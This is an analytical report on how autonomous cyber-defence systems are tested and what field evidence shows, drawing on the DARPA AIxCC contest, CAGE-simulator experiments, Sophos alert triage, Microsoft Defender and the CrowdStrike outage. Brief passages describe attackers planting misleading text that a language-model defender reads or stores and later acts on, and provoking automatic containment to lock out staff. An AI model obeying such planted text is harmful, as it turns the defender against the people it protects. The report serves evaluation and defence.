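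The reviewers found 145 wrong patches that had passed every check. The most common fault, in 55 patches, was changing the program's normal behavior. Another 38 patches hid the symptom without removing the cause. For example, some agents enlarged a block of memory to stop an overflow but did not fix the miscalculation that caused it. In a Wireshark challenge, many agents relied on the length given in a packet, which an attacker can set to any number.

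Asking one model to choose among several agents' patches helped. Choosing from three gave the best results on average, and adding more candidates did not reliably improve them. These results predate several newer models, which may do better. However, as the contest's data becomes public, future models may train on the answers, and a good score on the old flaws will be weaker evidence. OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) describe a new benchmark, CRSBench, that mixes contest flaws with ones Team Atlanta wrote.

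The finalists' own patches are harder to judge. Under the contest's rules, 99 of the 202 patches that counted (49%) were accurate, with wide variation between teams. Zhang and colleagues infer from the higher rates that most finalists produced fewer wrong patches than the baseline agents did. The comparison is only rough. The contest counted redundant patches as inaccurate, which makes the finalists look worse than they were. But their rates may also be too high, because the contest's tests could miss faults like the one in Commons Compress, and the calculation excluded patches that failed a project's own tests. Shellphish's 100% comes from only 11 patches, which its system had filtered strictly, partly by running a fuzzer on each patched program for five minutes.

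Checking patches by hand costs far more than generating them. The baseline agents' model use cost $341, but the review took two person-weeks. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* reports a cost of $2.11 to $2.81 per attempt with mid-2026 models, and notes that this excludes confirming that the patch closes the flaw and preserves the program's behaviour. DARPA's figure of $152 per task likewise covers only computing and model use.

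### From the contest to maintainers

The count of real flaws rose after the contest. DARPA announced 18, and Zhang and colleagues list 25 in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, reports that engineers reproduced 27. A reproducible crash is not necessarily a security flaw. The Apache POI project, for instance, tells users to expect errors of any type when it processes documents, so it does not treat such errors as vulnerabilities. Maintainers had already fixed some of the other issues, and an existing fuzzing service had found one before the contest systems did. Woeste does not say how many of the 27 the maintainers accepted as security flaws, or how many of the systems' patches they adopted.

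DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million to use their systems on important software. By March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Woeste gives figures for individual teams, and those counts may include some of the 83 flaws.

| Team | Flaws reported | Confirmed by maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
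| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 43 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta | 25 | 17 | 9 |

Maintainers had confirmed a little over two-thirds of each team's reports, and some of the rest may have been waiting for an answer. This is better evidence of usefulness than the contest score, because people responsible for the software judged the flaws real and worth fixing. The figures are less informative about automatic repair, because they don't separate cases in which the maintainer used the system's patch from those in which the maintainer accepted the report but wrote a different patch.

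Cybersecurity Dive reports that, to use their systems outside the contest, the teams had to adapt them to find real flaws instead of planted ones, write reports that people could read, and handle a wider range of inputs. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system for medical devices, whose software usually comes without readable source code. Operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the technology, and Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them.

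*From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) explains that many of the published systems also depended on the contest's computing setup. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) now hosts OSS-CRS, a framework for running such systems elsewhere and combining several of them. In July 2026, OpenSSF members noted that OSS-CRS still could not choose its own targets, carry knowledge from one project to another or resume an interrupted search.

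OpenSSF also plans to have people help check reports and patches before they reach maintainers, and Diecks cites Team Atlanta's review of 630 patches as a reason. So the systems that worked alone for 143 hours now mostly make proposals for people to approve. That is sensible while a fifth or more of passing patches are wrong, but later use therefore provides little evidence of how the systems would perform if they installed their own patches.

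### The flaws nobody planted

All seven systems found at least one of the real flaws, which nobody had described to the organisers or the teams. This is unusually direct evidence that a system can handle cases outside its scenario library. However, it covers only flaws that triggered a detectable error through a harness, because the systems could not prove any others. Many of the 25 flaws involved a program running out of memory.

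Planted flaws offer a way to estimate how many real ones the systems missed. If real flaws were as easy to find as planted ones, the systems would have found 86% of them too. The 25 real flaws they found would then imply a total of about 29, with about four missed.

That estimate is almost certainly too low. The organisers made sure that a harness could reach each planted flaw, and an ordinary fuzzer could find half of them within hours. The real flaws left in these programs had often survived years of fuzzing. They were probably harder to find, so the systems probably missed a larger share of them.

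OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, gives some idea of how many real flaws the finalists may have missed. It was one of the contest's targets, and Zhang and colleagues list no real flaw that any finalist found in it. In January 2026 its maintainers announced twelve new flaws, and Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes the company AISLE as saying that its AI system discovered them all. AISLE searched over the autumn and winter of 2025, while the finalists had 12 hours. The twelve can't all be counted as misses, because some may not have existed in the contest's copy or may have been out of reach of its harnesses.

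The systems also repaired a smaller share of the real flaws they found (12 of 25, or 48%) than of the planted ones (80%). DARPA's earlier count included 11 patches, all for Java programs, and none for the six real flaws in C programs. The gap is only a rough guide because the numbers are small and the two sets contained different kinds of flaw. But an owner who expected the systems to repair 80% of real flaws would have been too optimistic, even though the systems, the week and the collection of programs were the same.

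## Attacks that the scenarios left out

The finalists in DARPA's contest found some real flaws that nobody had planted. Most tests, though, include only attacks the testers thought of. How well an autonomous defensive system handles other attacks depends on what is new about them.

Some attacks use familiar steps and are new only in their order, speed or target. Fidelis Security, a vendor, describes an intrusion in which several AI agents attacked the victim's cloud accounts, login systems and software-building tools at the same time. None of their techniques was new, but a defender that had practised on one step at a time would have had to deal with several at once.

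In other cases the technique itself is new, such as breaking in through a software flaw that nobody has reported. The defender's sensors may not detect the attack, and the defender's usual countermeasures may not stop it.

An attack can also target the defensive system. An intruder might switch off its sensors, plant misleading text for a language-model agent to read, or provoke the system into locking out the people it protects.

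Whether an attack counts as a new technique or a new arrangement of known ones depends on how finely one classifies attacks, and so does the Good–Turing estimate. For example, ATT&CK assigns a single ID, T1190, to break-ins through any flaw in a public-facing server, whether or not anyone has reported the flaw before.

### Changing the attacker after training

Some researchers train a defender against one attacker and test it against another. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, using a modified version of the second CAGE network with 16 machines, including three critical servers: a login server, a database server and a front-end server. They trained the defenders against attackers that explore the network at random, then tested them against three versions of the B-line attacker, each aimed at critical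 servers. These versions had no new actions, so only their routes and targets were unfamiliar.

| Attacker | Trained defender's score | Damage to critical servers, trained defender (0 is best) | Damage to critical servers, defender that only watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random exploration (familiar) | −588 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| B-line, confidentiality | −317 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| B-line, integrity | −295 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
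| B-line, availability | −296 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The defenders lost only about half as many points on the usual score against unfamiliar attackers as against familiar ones, but damage to the three critical servers increased and was almost as bad as with no defence. The score leaves out those servers, so a tester who looked only at the score would have concluded that the defence carried over well to new attackers.

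Mujtaba and colleagues also trained defenders with a bonus for protecting the critical servers. On the 16-machine network, this cut the damage from the availability attacker to almost nothing, although the defenders had not trained against it. On a 46-machine network, the same training left the damage at 0.53. A simple rule, which switches to protecting the critical servers once one of them has been hit, kept the damage at 0.13 on both networks. The bonus also made defenders do worse against an attacker that targeted other machines, losing 955 points instead of 729 on the small network. The researchers trained new defenders for each network size, so the results don't show how a defender trained on one network would perform on a larger one.

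*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) tests each defence only against the attack that prompted it. Language-model agents read the record of an attack and propose ways to harden the network against it. They apply each change to an emulated network that runs real firewall and router software, and the system then replays exactly the same attack. A change succeeds if fewer of the attack's steps work and two checks show that the network still carries ordinary traffic. Of the 583 changes that the full system tried, 46.7% succeeded. It is unknown how many would hinder a different attacker. The paper excludes adaptive attackers from its claims and leaves a test with a second attack for later work.

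Replaying a scripted attack tends to favour narrow fixes. About nine in ten of the successes came from two categories of change that include removing permission to run particular programs the attacker had used. Some such changes failed because the script already had an equivalent program available, and an attacker free to choose would presumably find equivalents more often. The agents that proposed the changes had also read a report of the same attack that was later used to test those changes. The researchers acknowledge that this could lead to fixes tuned to the replay, though they told the agents to propose only reusable controls.

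A small change in an attacker's timing can make a defence score much worse. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made the two scripted attackers from the second CAGE Challenge do nothing on about half of their turns, as a slower human intruder might. The challenge's winning entry classifies the attacker it faces and then uses a strategy trained for that one. It misidentified the exploring attacker when that attacker slowed down, and in the worst case it lost about 21 times as many points as before.

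King and colleagues' agent did about as well against the slower attackers as against the originals, or better. But this success did not carry over to a changed network. When they shuffled the order in which the simulator lists the machines, the agent scored −1,951, about as badly as acting at random.

Inventing good new attackers is hard, which is one reason few experiments test defenders against them. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) cites this difficulty as its reason for using only the challenge's two scripted attackers. A defender trained against one and tested against the other lost 16 or 21 points on average, depending on which was used for training. These losses are modest, but the two scripts share the same actions and final target.

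### New steps as well as a new order

*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) tested attacks in a new order and attacks with new techniques separately. The defenders were the challenge's winning entry and KEEP, a later design from King's group. Neither had ever let the scripted attackers disrupt the operational server. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train new attackers against each defender, without changing the defender.

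Some of these attackers had only the original actions. Others could also flood a machine with traffic or use a stealthy break-in that the simulated monitoring notices 10% of the time instead of 95%. The percentages below are the share of turns in which the attacker disrupted the operational server.

| Attacker | Winning entry: disruption | KEEP: disruption | KEEP: score | KEEP: score after retraining |
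|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% | 0% | −15 to −17 | −18 to −25 |
| Learned, original actions | 66% | 0% | −42 | −36 |
| Learned, with flooding | 61% | 43% | −392 | −21 |
| Learned, with stealthy break-in | 72% | 71% | −758 | −55 |
| Learned, with both | 67% | 63% | −894 | −40 |

A new order of known steps was enough to defeat the winning entry. KEEP withstood that but failed once the attacker had new techniques.

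KEEP's sensors gave it enough information to respond to the new attackers, but it had not learned how. Although the stealthy break-in hides most of what the attacker does, disruption fell to 8% of turns or less when Potteiger and colleagues retrained KEEP against the new attackers with the same sensors. Retraining made it only slightly worse against the scripted attackers.

KEEP's scores after retraining are encouraging, but they come from tests against the attackers it had just trained on. The researchers do not report letting the attackers train again afterward, so KEEP may have learned to stop those attackers while remaining weak against new ones.

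### When the attacker can try again

A fixed test usually reports the share of attacks that the system stopped, but a real attacker who fails can try something else. In one case Microsoft describes, Defender blocked an administrator account that an intruder was using, and the intruder then tried to reset the passwords of that account and others.

Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

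1 − (1 − p)^k

If a defence stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. The chance reaches 50% at 69 attempts.

To keep the attacker's chance of getting in below 5% over 100 attempts, p has to be no more than about 0.05%. By the earlier calculation for clean runs, a tester would need roughly 5,840 trials without a failure to show this. A clean run of 36 scenarios cannot rule out a failure rate of 8%, and at that rate an attacker with 36 attempts gets in 95% of the time. In general, a clean run of any length cannot rule out a failure rate at which an attacker with the same number of attempts would get in 95% of the time.

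A hundred attempts is not many for an automated attacker. SANS, a security-training organisation, reports that an AI agent that attacked one company issued about 20,000 commands, and that about four days passed between its first reconnaissance and the full attack. Most of those commands were probably not separate attempts to break in, but if only one in 200 was, the agent made 100 attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Repeating an identical attempt may gain the attacker nothing, but learning from each failure raises the chance of success above the formula's estimate. If that chance starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after each failure, the attacker has an 83% chance of getting in within 50 attempts, compared with 39% if it stays at 1%.

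Failed attempts can also help the defender. If each failure carries a 10% chance that the defender notices and removes the attacker for good, an attacker with a constant 1% chance of success per attempt gets in only about 9% of the time, however long they keep trying. A test should therefore record whether the system noticed a failed attempt and what it did next. This protection doesn't apply when attackers can practise on their own copy of the defence. Each learned attacker in the experiment by Potteiger and colleagues had 12,500 practice games.

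Studies of adaptive attackers have generally found that defences that do well in fixed tests do much worse when the attacker can adjust to them. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reports an average performance loss of 628% for four defenders from the fourth CAGE Challenge.

### Turning containment against its owner

An attacker may be able to disrupt a company without defeating its defences. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper that the SANS Institute published in May, examines attacks that deliberately trigger automatic containment so that the defensive system shuts people out.

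Enriquez tested this on Microsoft Defender in a small practice network with 18 accounts. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Defender disabled all 18, including the domain administrator account, which controls the others. Nobody could use the network's login system afterwards.

A Microsoft spokesperson told CSO Online that the company had no comment on the paper. Microsoft advises customers to leave automatic containment on, saying that turning it off materially increases the risk from attacks in which a delay of minutes matters. It recommends adjusting the level of automation for each group of devices and excluding particular users, devices or network addresses where necessary. It also says customers can reverse automatic actions at any time.

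The experiment shows that the fault is possible, but not how often the attack would work against a larger company that had set exclusions. CSO Online's article connects the result with Defender's new ability to isolate devices, but Defender disabled accounts in the test.

The main lesson for test design is that grading actions one at a time can miss the harm. Defender was responding to behaviour that looked like a real intrusion, so an examiner might mark many of the 18 actions as correct. Those actions could even improve a precision figure like the 99% that Microsoft reports, while the company came to a standstill. A test also needs to measure the combined effect, such as the share of staff locked out and the time taken to restore their access. Some scenarios should include an attacker whose goal is disruption, since most attackers in earlier tests wanted data or control.

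Tests should also include the people who work alongside the software. Enriquez describes a real incident in spring 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a fake website. Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The containment was justified, but the security analysts did not realise that Defender was responsible, so they mistook the restrictions for a spreading attack and called in senior staff.

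If a language-model defender keeps notes from one incident to the next, an attacker could also plant text that it stores and acts on weeks later. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests these delayed attacks. OpenSec includes planted text but covers a single incident of at most 15 steps.

### How far the remedies reach

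The simplest remedy is to withhold some scenarios until the final test, so that developers can't tune a system to them, as vendors can with the attackers MITRE announces in advance. Withheld scenarios can reveal weaknesses even if they differ only slightly from the others. When Ondřej and colleagues withheld one of six address layouts from their attacking agents, even some methods designed to adapt lost part of their skill.

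A withheld scenario is new to the developer, but it can test a new technique or an attack on the defensive system only if its writer thinks of one. It will usually test known steps in a new order. Once developers have seen the result and repaired the fault, the scenario is no longer secret and the tester needs another. Frydman and colleagues could use withheld scenarios by exposing each hardened network to an attack that their agents had never read about.

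Generated variants are easier to produce in large numbers, because a program can change the order, timing and targets of an attack and the network around it. King and colleagues needed only one extra rule to slow their attackers, and Mujtaba and colleagues published a generator for networks of different sizes. If the tester draws variants at random, the results also give a valid failure rate for the attacks the generator covers.

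That range includes new arrangements of the techniques on the generator's list, but no techniques missing from it. KEEP might have passed such a test, because even an attacker that had learned how best to combine the original actions never disrupted the server. Adding one action to the list defeated KEEP. A generator can produce attacks on the defensive system if someone includes disruption among the attacker's goals, but it will not add that goal itself.

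Independent attack teams can produce all three kinds of unforeseen attack if the rules of the test let them target the defensive system, see how it reacted and try again. A team that is only allowed to replay an agreed script adds little to a fixed test. Even an unrestricted team can use only the techniques it knows or can discover in the time available.

When a team fails to defeat a defence, how much we learn depends on how capable the team was. Potteiger and colleagues first trained attackers with the reward that the CAGE simulator supplies. Using the original set of actions, these attackers disrupted the server defended by the winning entry on 3% of turns. Attackers with the same actions, but a reward that guided them through the stages of an attack, disrupted it on 66%. Testing with only the first attackers would have made the defence look nearly safe. A report of a failed attack should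 therefore state who tried, for how long and how many times.

Limits on what defensive software may do are most useful when an attacker targets that software, because they work however the attacker provokes it. Enriquez recommends safeguards based on an account's privileges, as well as limits on the system as a whole. For example, a cap of five disabled accounts an hour would have left 13 of the 18 accounts working for the first hour.

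Limits on the software's actions do not stop an intruder who uses a new technique or a new order of steps, and they can weaken containment. With the same cap, an intruder who had stolen 20 accounts would keep at least 15 of them for the first hour. The software could not stop an intruder from using a captured account that was on the excluded list.

Limits can also have gaps. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365* describes an earlier stage at which Microsoft excluded key systems from automatic disruption. Excluding important machines is not enough if the software can still disable the accounts that administer them. Testers should therefore attack the limits as well, for instance by provoking many containments at once, and check that staff can still log in to reverse them.

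## Records from systems in use

An owner who doesn't yet trust a defensive system to act can run it in shadow mode on the live network, where it makes decisions but doesn't carry them out. The employees, their software and their odd habits are real, so nobody has to simulate the ordinary users who caused so much trouble on the Crate range. Once the owner lets the system act, its successes and mistakes become a field record, although usually only the vendor can read all of it.

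### Thirty days of watching

Defender's attack surface reduction rules each block one kind of risky behaviour, such as running a program that few other computers have. The rules have a shadow mode, called audit mode, that logs what they would have blocked. Microsoft suggests auditing for about 30 days so that the customer can find legitimate programs that need an exemption. Three rules can usually start blocking without an audit, but all the others need one first.

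Blocking then starts with the rule that has fired least often, on a small group of machines called a ring. Microsoft advises auditing again in each new ring before blocking there. Some rules also have a warn mode, which shows employees a warning they can click past. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends a similar sequence and tells organisations to return rules that cause problems to audit mode.

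An audit measures how often a rule would interfere with real work, but a month-long audit can miss infrequent jobs. A 30-day audit has about a one in three chance of including a payroll job that runs once a quarter, and about a one in twelve chance of including a year-end job. Even if there are no false blocks in those 30 days, the rule could still interfere with something on nearly one day in ten, by the earlier calculation for clean runs.

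The number of logged events is also a poor measure of harm. One of the three rules that can skip the audit protects stored login secrets, yet Microsoft warns that it is especially noisy because many legitimate programs read from the same place. Most of these programs presumably keep working when the rule denies them access.

Like recorded traffic, an audit can't show how an attacker would have responded. Suppose a system in shadow mode decides at 10:00 to isolate a laptop that an intruder controls. The laptop stays connected, and at 10:20 the intruder reaches a file server, which the system also decides to isolate. The log now contains two correct decisions. But if the system had actually isolated the laptop, the intruder might never have reached the server, or might have switched to another stolen account at 10:01. Only the first decision in each incident is made under the conditions the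 system would face in use.

The same applies to mistakes. If the system wrongly decides to isolate an accountant's computer at 09:00, the log may contain thirty more wrong decisions about that computer by the evening, even though carrying out the first one would have cut it off.

Shadow mode, like a recording, suits triage better. The owner can compare the system's verdicts with those of the analysts handling the same alerts.

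### A system that closes alerts

The most informative field record of this kind comes from Sophos, which monitors networks for other companies. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes software that learned to predict which alerts Sophos's analysts would investigate and now closes many of the rest before anyone sees them.

For each new alert, AACT looks up what analysts did with similar alerts over the past day, week and month, both at that customer and across all customers. Alerts are similar if they report the same kind of behaviour or involve the same account or machine. A statistical model made of many small decision trees uses this history to estimate the probability that an analyst would open an investigation. AACT closes the alert if the probability is below a cut-off. Because the model uses each customer's own history, it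 can treat an alert type as noise at a company where a harmless scanner usually causes it, and as a warning elsewhere.

When a system that learns from analysts closes alerts itself, the analysts no longer correct its mistakes on those alerts. Sophos therefore sends people a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed. Their verdicts provide new training data and a count of misses, a figure that most field records lack.

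Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Its miss rate was 1.36%, with a miss defined by Turcotte and colleagues as an alert that deserved investigation but was closed. In a related six-month dataset, analysts had investigated 13% of alerts. If the same share of AACT's alerts deserved investigation, a 1.36% miss rate would mean roughly 5,700 misses, which the researchers put at fewer than one a week per customer.

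An intruder often sets off several alerts, so a system can miss one and still detect the intrusion. For all but two of the alerts AACT missed, the same security event had produced another alert that AACT handled correctly. Those two misses were found later.

These are good results, but they depend on the analysts' judgment. If AACT and the person checking the sample both classify an intrusion as harmless, it counts as a correct closure. Attacks that set off no alert don't enter the calculation. The sample deliberately over-represents rare kinds of alert, so the overall rate is accurate only if Sophos corrected for that. Turcotte and colleagues do not describe a correction or give the sample's size. The count of two is a minimum, because a missed event outside the sample becomes known only if somebody notices it another way.

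Analysts' labelling mistakes caused both of the complete misses. An attacker could try to cause such mistakes by repeatedly producing alerts that look harmless. Turcotte and colleagues think this is unlikely because a sophisticated attacker would rather avoid setting off alerts at all. That is reasonable, but the two misses show that labelling mistakes can hide a real incident even when nobody causes them deliberately.

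### The same system in a test and in service

Turcotte and colleagues also tested AACT on simulated attacks, using 2.7 million alerts from eight test networks run by the Austrian Institute of Technology. Readers can therefore compare AACT's test score with its field record.

| Alerts | Cut-off | Alerts closed | Important alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks | 0.5 | 95.5% | 9.0% |
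| Sophos's recorded alerts | 0.5 | not given | 21.8% |
| Sophos's recorded alerts | Chosen for few misses | 34% | 1.5% |
| Sophos's live service | Chosen for few misses | 61% | 1.36% |

The simulated alerts were easier for AACT than those in Sophos's records. At the same cut-off of 0.5, AACT missed more than twice as large a share of important alerts in the records as in the simulation. The miss rate in the simulation was more than six times the live one, but the two rates are not directly comparable. In the simulation, AACT closed every alert it scored as having less than an even chance of mattering, while the live service closes alerts more cautiously.

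The simulation had only 93 kinds of alert, compared with about 4,000 in Sophos's records. In the simulation, a simple rule based on how often each kind had previously been malicious did nearly as well as AACT, missing 12.4% of important alerts while closing the same number of alerts overall. But the simulation counted an alert as important if it was linked to an attack, while the Sophos data counted it as important if an analyst chose to investigate it. Analysts' choices may be harder to predict, so the simulation's simplicity may not explain the whole gap.

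The shares of alerts closed are even less comparable. The simulated alerts came straight from the detectors, whereas Sophos had already removed duplicates and obvious noise from its alerts. AACT had also closed the easiest alerts before the recorded set was assembled, which is why it could remove only another 34%.

DeepCase, a rival to AACT, missed 33% of the attack alerts in the simulation. Turcotte and colleagues could not compare the two systems fairly on Sophos's alerts, because DeepCase groups alerts by a single machine or account and Sophos's alerts often involve several. The evidence that AACT outperforms DeepCase therefore comes only from the simulation.

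Almost no other system has a scenario score and a field record that are comparable. Defender comes close, but the laboratory experiments measured how much of an attack it prevented, while Microsoft's field figure measures how often its actions were justified. The DARPA contest systems later found flaws in working software, but nobody knows how many that software contained. One method listed in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* reduced the need for analysts' labels to a third but had run only in simulation, and another used real alerts from a single organisation.

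Other evidence from real alerts tends to leave out the threats a system missed. *Carbon Filter* (Oliver and Batta, 2024) reports that its system at Broadcom improved the ratio of real to false alerts sixfold across tens of millions of alerts from customers. If one alert in 10,000 was real beforehand, about one in 1,700 would be real afterwards. That would save analysts a great deal of work, but automatic containment based on the remaining alerts would still be unsafe.

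Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, tested a group of language-model agents on several thousand recorded investigations from working SOCs. They report a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. But they describe calculating this rate from alerts that the system had judged to need no action, where errors would be missed incidents, not false alarms. Their main score for alerts that did need action, 0.78, combines misses and false alarms, so the system could have missed anywhere from none to 36% of those alerts.

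In a more recent example, InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* reports that a group of AI agents in the core of a large telecom operator's 5G network cut average detection and response times by 40% and human work by a factor of twelve. These figures measure speed and labour, and a system could improve both while missing more attacks.

### What 99% precision leaves out

Microsoft has published the largest record on containment. Its main figure is the precision of at least 99% mentioned earlier, which Microsoft says comes from live data. Microsoft itself judges whether each detection was correct, by combining the outputs of machine-learning models, evidence from its other products and experts' classification of incidents. If an administrator's unusual but legitimate work looks malicious to both the detector and the models that check it, and no expert corrects them, the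 mistake is counted as a correct detection.

A figure this high would be almost impossible to check in a laboratory. Suppose one alert in 10,000 comes from a real attack and a system acts on 70% of those. To reach 99% precision, it can act wrongly on only about one harmless alert in 1.4 million. A tester would need over four million harmless cases without a mistake to confirm that, by the earlier calculation for clean runs. Defender combines alerts into incidents before it acts, which makes the task easier. Even so, only a system in wide use will process enough harmless events to test such a claim.

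A system can have high precision and still miss most attacks. If 1,000 customers are attacked and the system acts on the 99 most obvious attacks and one harmless case, its precision is 99%, but it has missed the other 901 attacks. A vendor could estimate how many attacks its system misses by having people search a random sample of machines on which the system took no action, much as Sophos has people check closed alerts. That would be slow and expensive, because an investigator may need hours for each machine and most machines would be clean.

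Customers are also better placed to report false positives than missed intrusions. Someone whose computer loses its connection will complain, and Microsoft lets customers mark alerts as false positives, but nobody can report an intrusion that Defender misses until somebody discovers it. Customers can stop a false positive from recurring by adding an exclusion for the harmless item. Microsoft warns that every exclusion lowers protection, so a customer who keeps adding them gradually ends up with a different system from the one whose precision was originally measured.

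Microsoft also publishes individual cases, and QNET's is the most detailed. In Microsoft's timeline, two separate detection engines raised alerts at 09:23:20. Defender decided to isolate the computer at 09:25:02, started the procedure 14 seconds later and finished at 09:25:28. The decision took 102 of the 128 seconds, which suggests that a faster network command would have made little difference.

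The case is good evidence that automatic isolation can work on a real employee's computer during a real attack. It is weaker evidence of what isolation prevented. Microsoft reports no attempt to move to other machines before or after the isolation, but an isolated computer can't reach other machines, so the absence of attempts afterwards was guaranteed. Before the first alert, the intruder had also begun preparing to keep access after a restart. It is plausible that the attack would have gone further without Defender, but this is a guess because there was no matching case without Defender to compare with QNET.

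The vendor also chose the case, and it has little reason to publicize one in which Defender isolated a computer too late or for no good reason. An accurate list of successes can look the same whether the system stops nine attacks in ten or one in ten. To tell which, a reader needs a record of every attack on a defined group of customers over a defined period, including attacks discovered later.

### An update that passed its checks

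Security software can cause widespread harm even when there is no attack for it to misjudge. On 19 July 2024, for example, an update from CrowdStrike crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers, according to The Stack.

The Falcon sensor, CrowdStrike's EDR software, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update to the sensor. New versions go first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files of detection patterns, which tell the sensor what behaviour to look for, did not go through these stages, because CrowdStrike used them to respond quickly to new attack methods.

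In February 2024, a new version of the sensor introduced a way to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. Each pattern for detecting these attacks had 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

The mismatch was harmless as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor did not need to look up the missing one. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) shows that every test before July used a wildcard in that field.

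| Stage | 21st field | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve automated test cases | Wildcard | Passed |
| Stress test on various systems, 5 March | Wildcard | Passed |
| Four patterns on customers' machines, March and April | Wildcard | Worked |
| Automatic check of the new file, July | Specific value | Passed, because the checker assumed 21 values |
| Customers' machines, 19 July | Specific value | Crashed |

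When the new pattern required a specific value, the sensor tried to read a 21st entry from a list of 20. This made it read memory beyond the end of the list, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that did not repair computers that had already crashed. Ten days after the release, about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

The earlier patterns had run on customers' machines for months without trouble. If each of 8.5 million machines counted as one clean trial, the calculation for clean runs would put the failure rate below about one in 2.8 million. Because every trial repeated the same condition, that estimate would not cover a pattern with a specific value in the last field. One test with such a value, run on the real sensor, would probably have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike has since added tests that put a specific value in each field in turn.

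The automatic check failed for a related reason. It compared the new file with a written definition that listed 21 fields, not with the sensor that would read the file. Littlewood and Strigini identified the same weakness in proofs.

Releasing the file in stages would have limited the damage even if nobody had foreseen the fault. Machines crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of the relevant kind of activity, so the first ones to receive the file would probably have failed quickly. If CrowdStrike had sent it to a random 1% of the 8.5 million affected machines and then waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. Starting with its own computers might have spared customers altogether. The company now releases patterns in stages and lets customers decide when and where to install them.

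A crashed computer can't report that it has crashed, so whoever monitors the first stage has to treat a machine that stops reporting as a possible crash. Rarer faults are harder to catch. If an update crashes one machine in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 machines in a first stage will crash. Staging also delays protection, which matters if attackers are already using the method a new pattern detects. If a company waits a day at each of three stages, the last customers get the pattern three days late.

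The same approach works for new powers as well as new files. An owner can allow automatic isolation on fifty computers before allowing it on five thousand, and will soon learn whether it disrupts common tasks. But fifty computers may go years without a serious attack, so a first stage without incidents is much better evidence about how much isolation disrupts work than about how well it protects.

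### What analysts trust a language model to do

In most SOCs, a language model's verdict still goes through a person before it affects the network. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations about where they would accept such models. Seven were analysts, nine were security engineers, three tested their own organisations' systems by attacking them, and six were managers or heads of security. All had used language models before.

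Most interviewees trusted the models with writing, such as incident reports and summaries of news about threats. One engineer's SOC was testing automatic report-writing at the time of the interview and later put it into service. For core decisions, such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents, a majority wanted help rather than automation. They usually complained that a general-purpose model lacks information about the organisation. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night.

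Practitioners disagreed about letting a model carry out containment. One analyst considered it too risky, but another thought delay was worse, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which flag an account that logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

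Thurner and colleagues collected opinions and experiences, not error rates. People interested in language models were more likely to volunteer, and most participants worked in Western Europe. The models were improving quickly while the interviews ran, from January 2025 to April 2026, so complaints about a model's technical ability may be out of date. Complaints about missing knowledge of the organisation probably stay relevant for longer, because even a better model has no information about the backups unless someone provides it.

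A majority wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. At least one recent model tended instead to miss attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model as a filter between detectors and analysts, in two-day runs that included unusual but legitimate events such as a reorganisation and a holiday. The model cut false alarms from about 33 a day to three, but it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts in which it had been shown part of an attack.

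Those closures left no alert in the analysts' queue for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had caught. At Sophos, another alert almost always remained. The systems and data are too different for a fair comparison, but AACT had a cautious cut-off and could draw on months of analysts' decisions about each customer. Those decisions provide roughly the local knowledge that the practitioners found lacking in language models.

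Practitioners rated their own over-reliance as the highest risk. A few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. One manager described how this could spread: the tool works, people skip a review because it is easier, and after a while the model is making the decisions without anyone having agreed to it. A head of security described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

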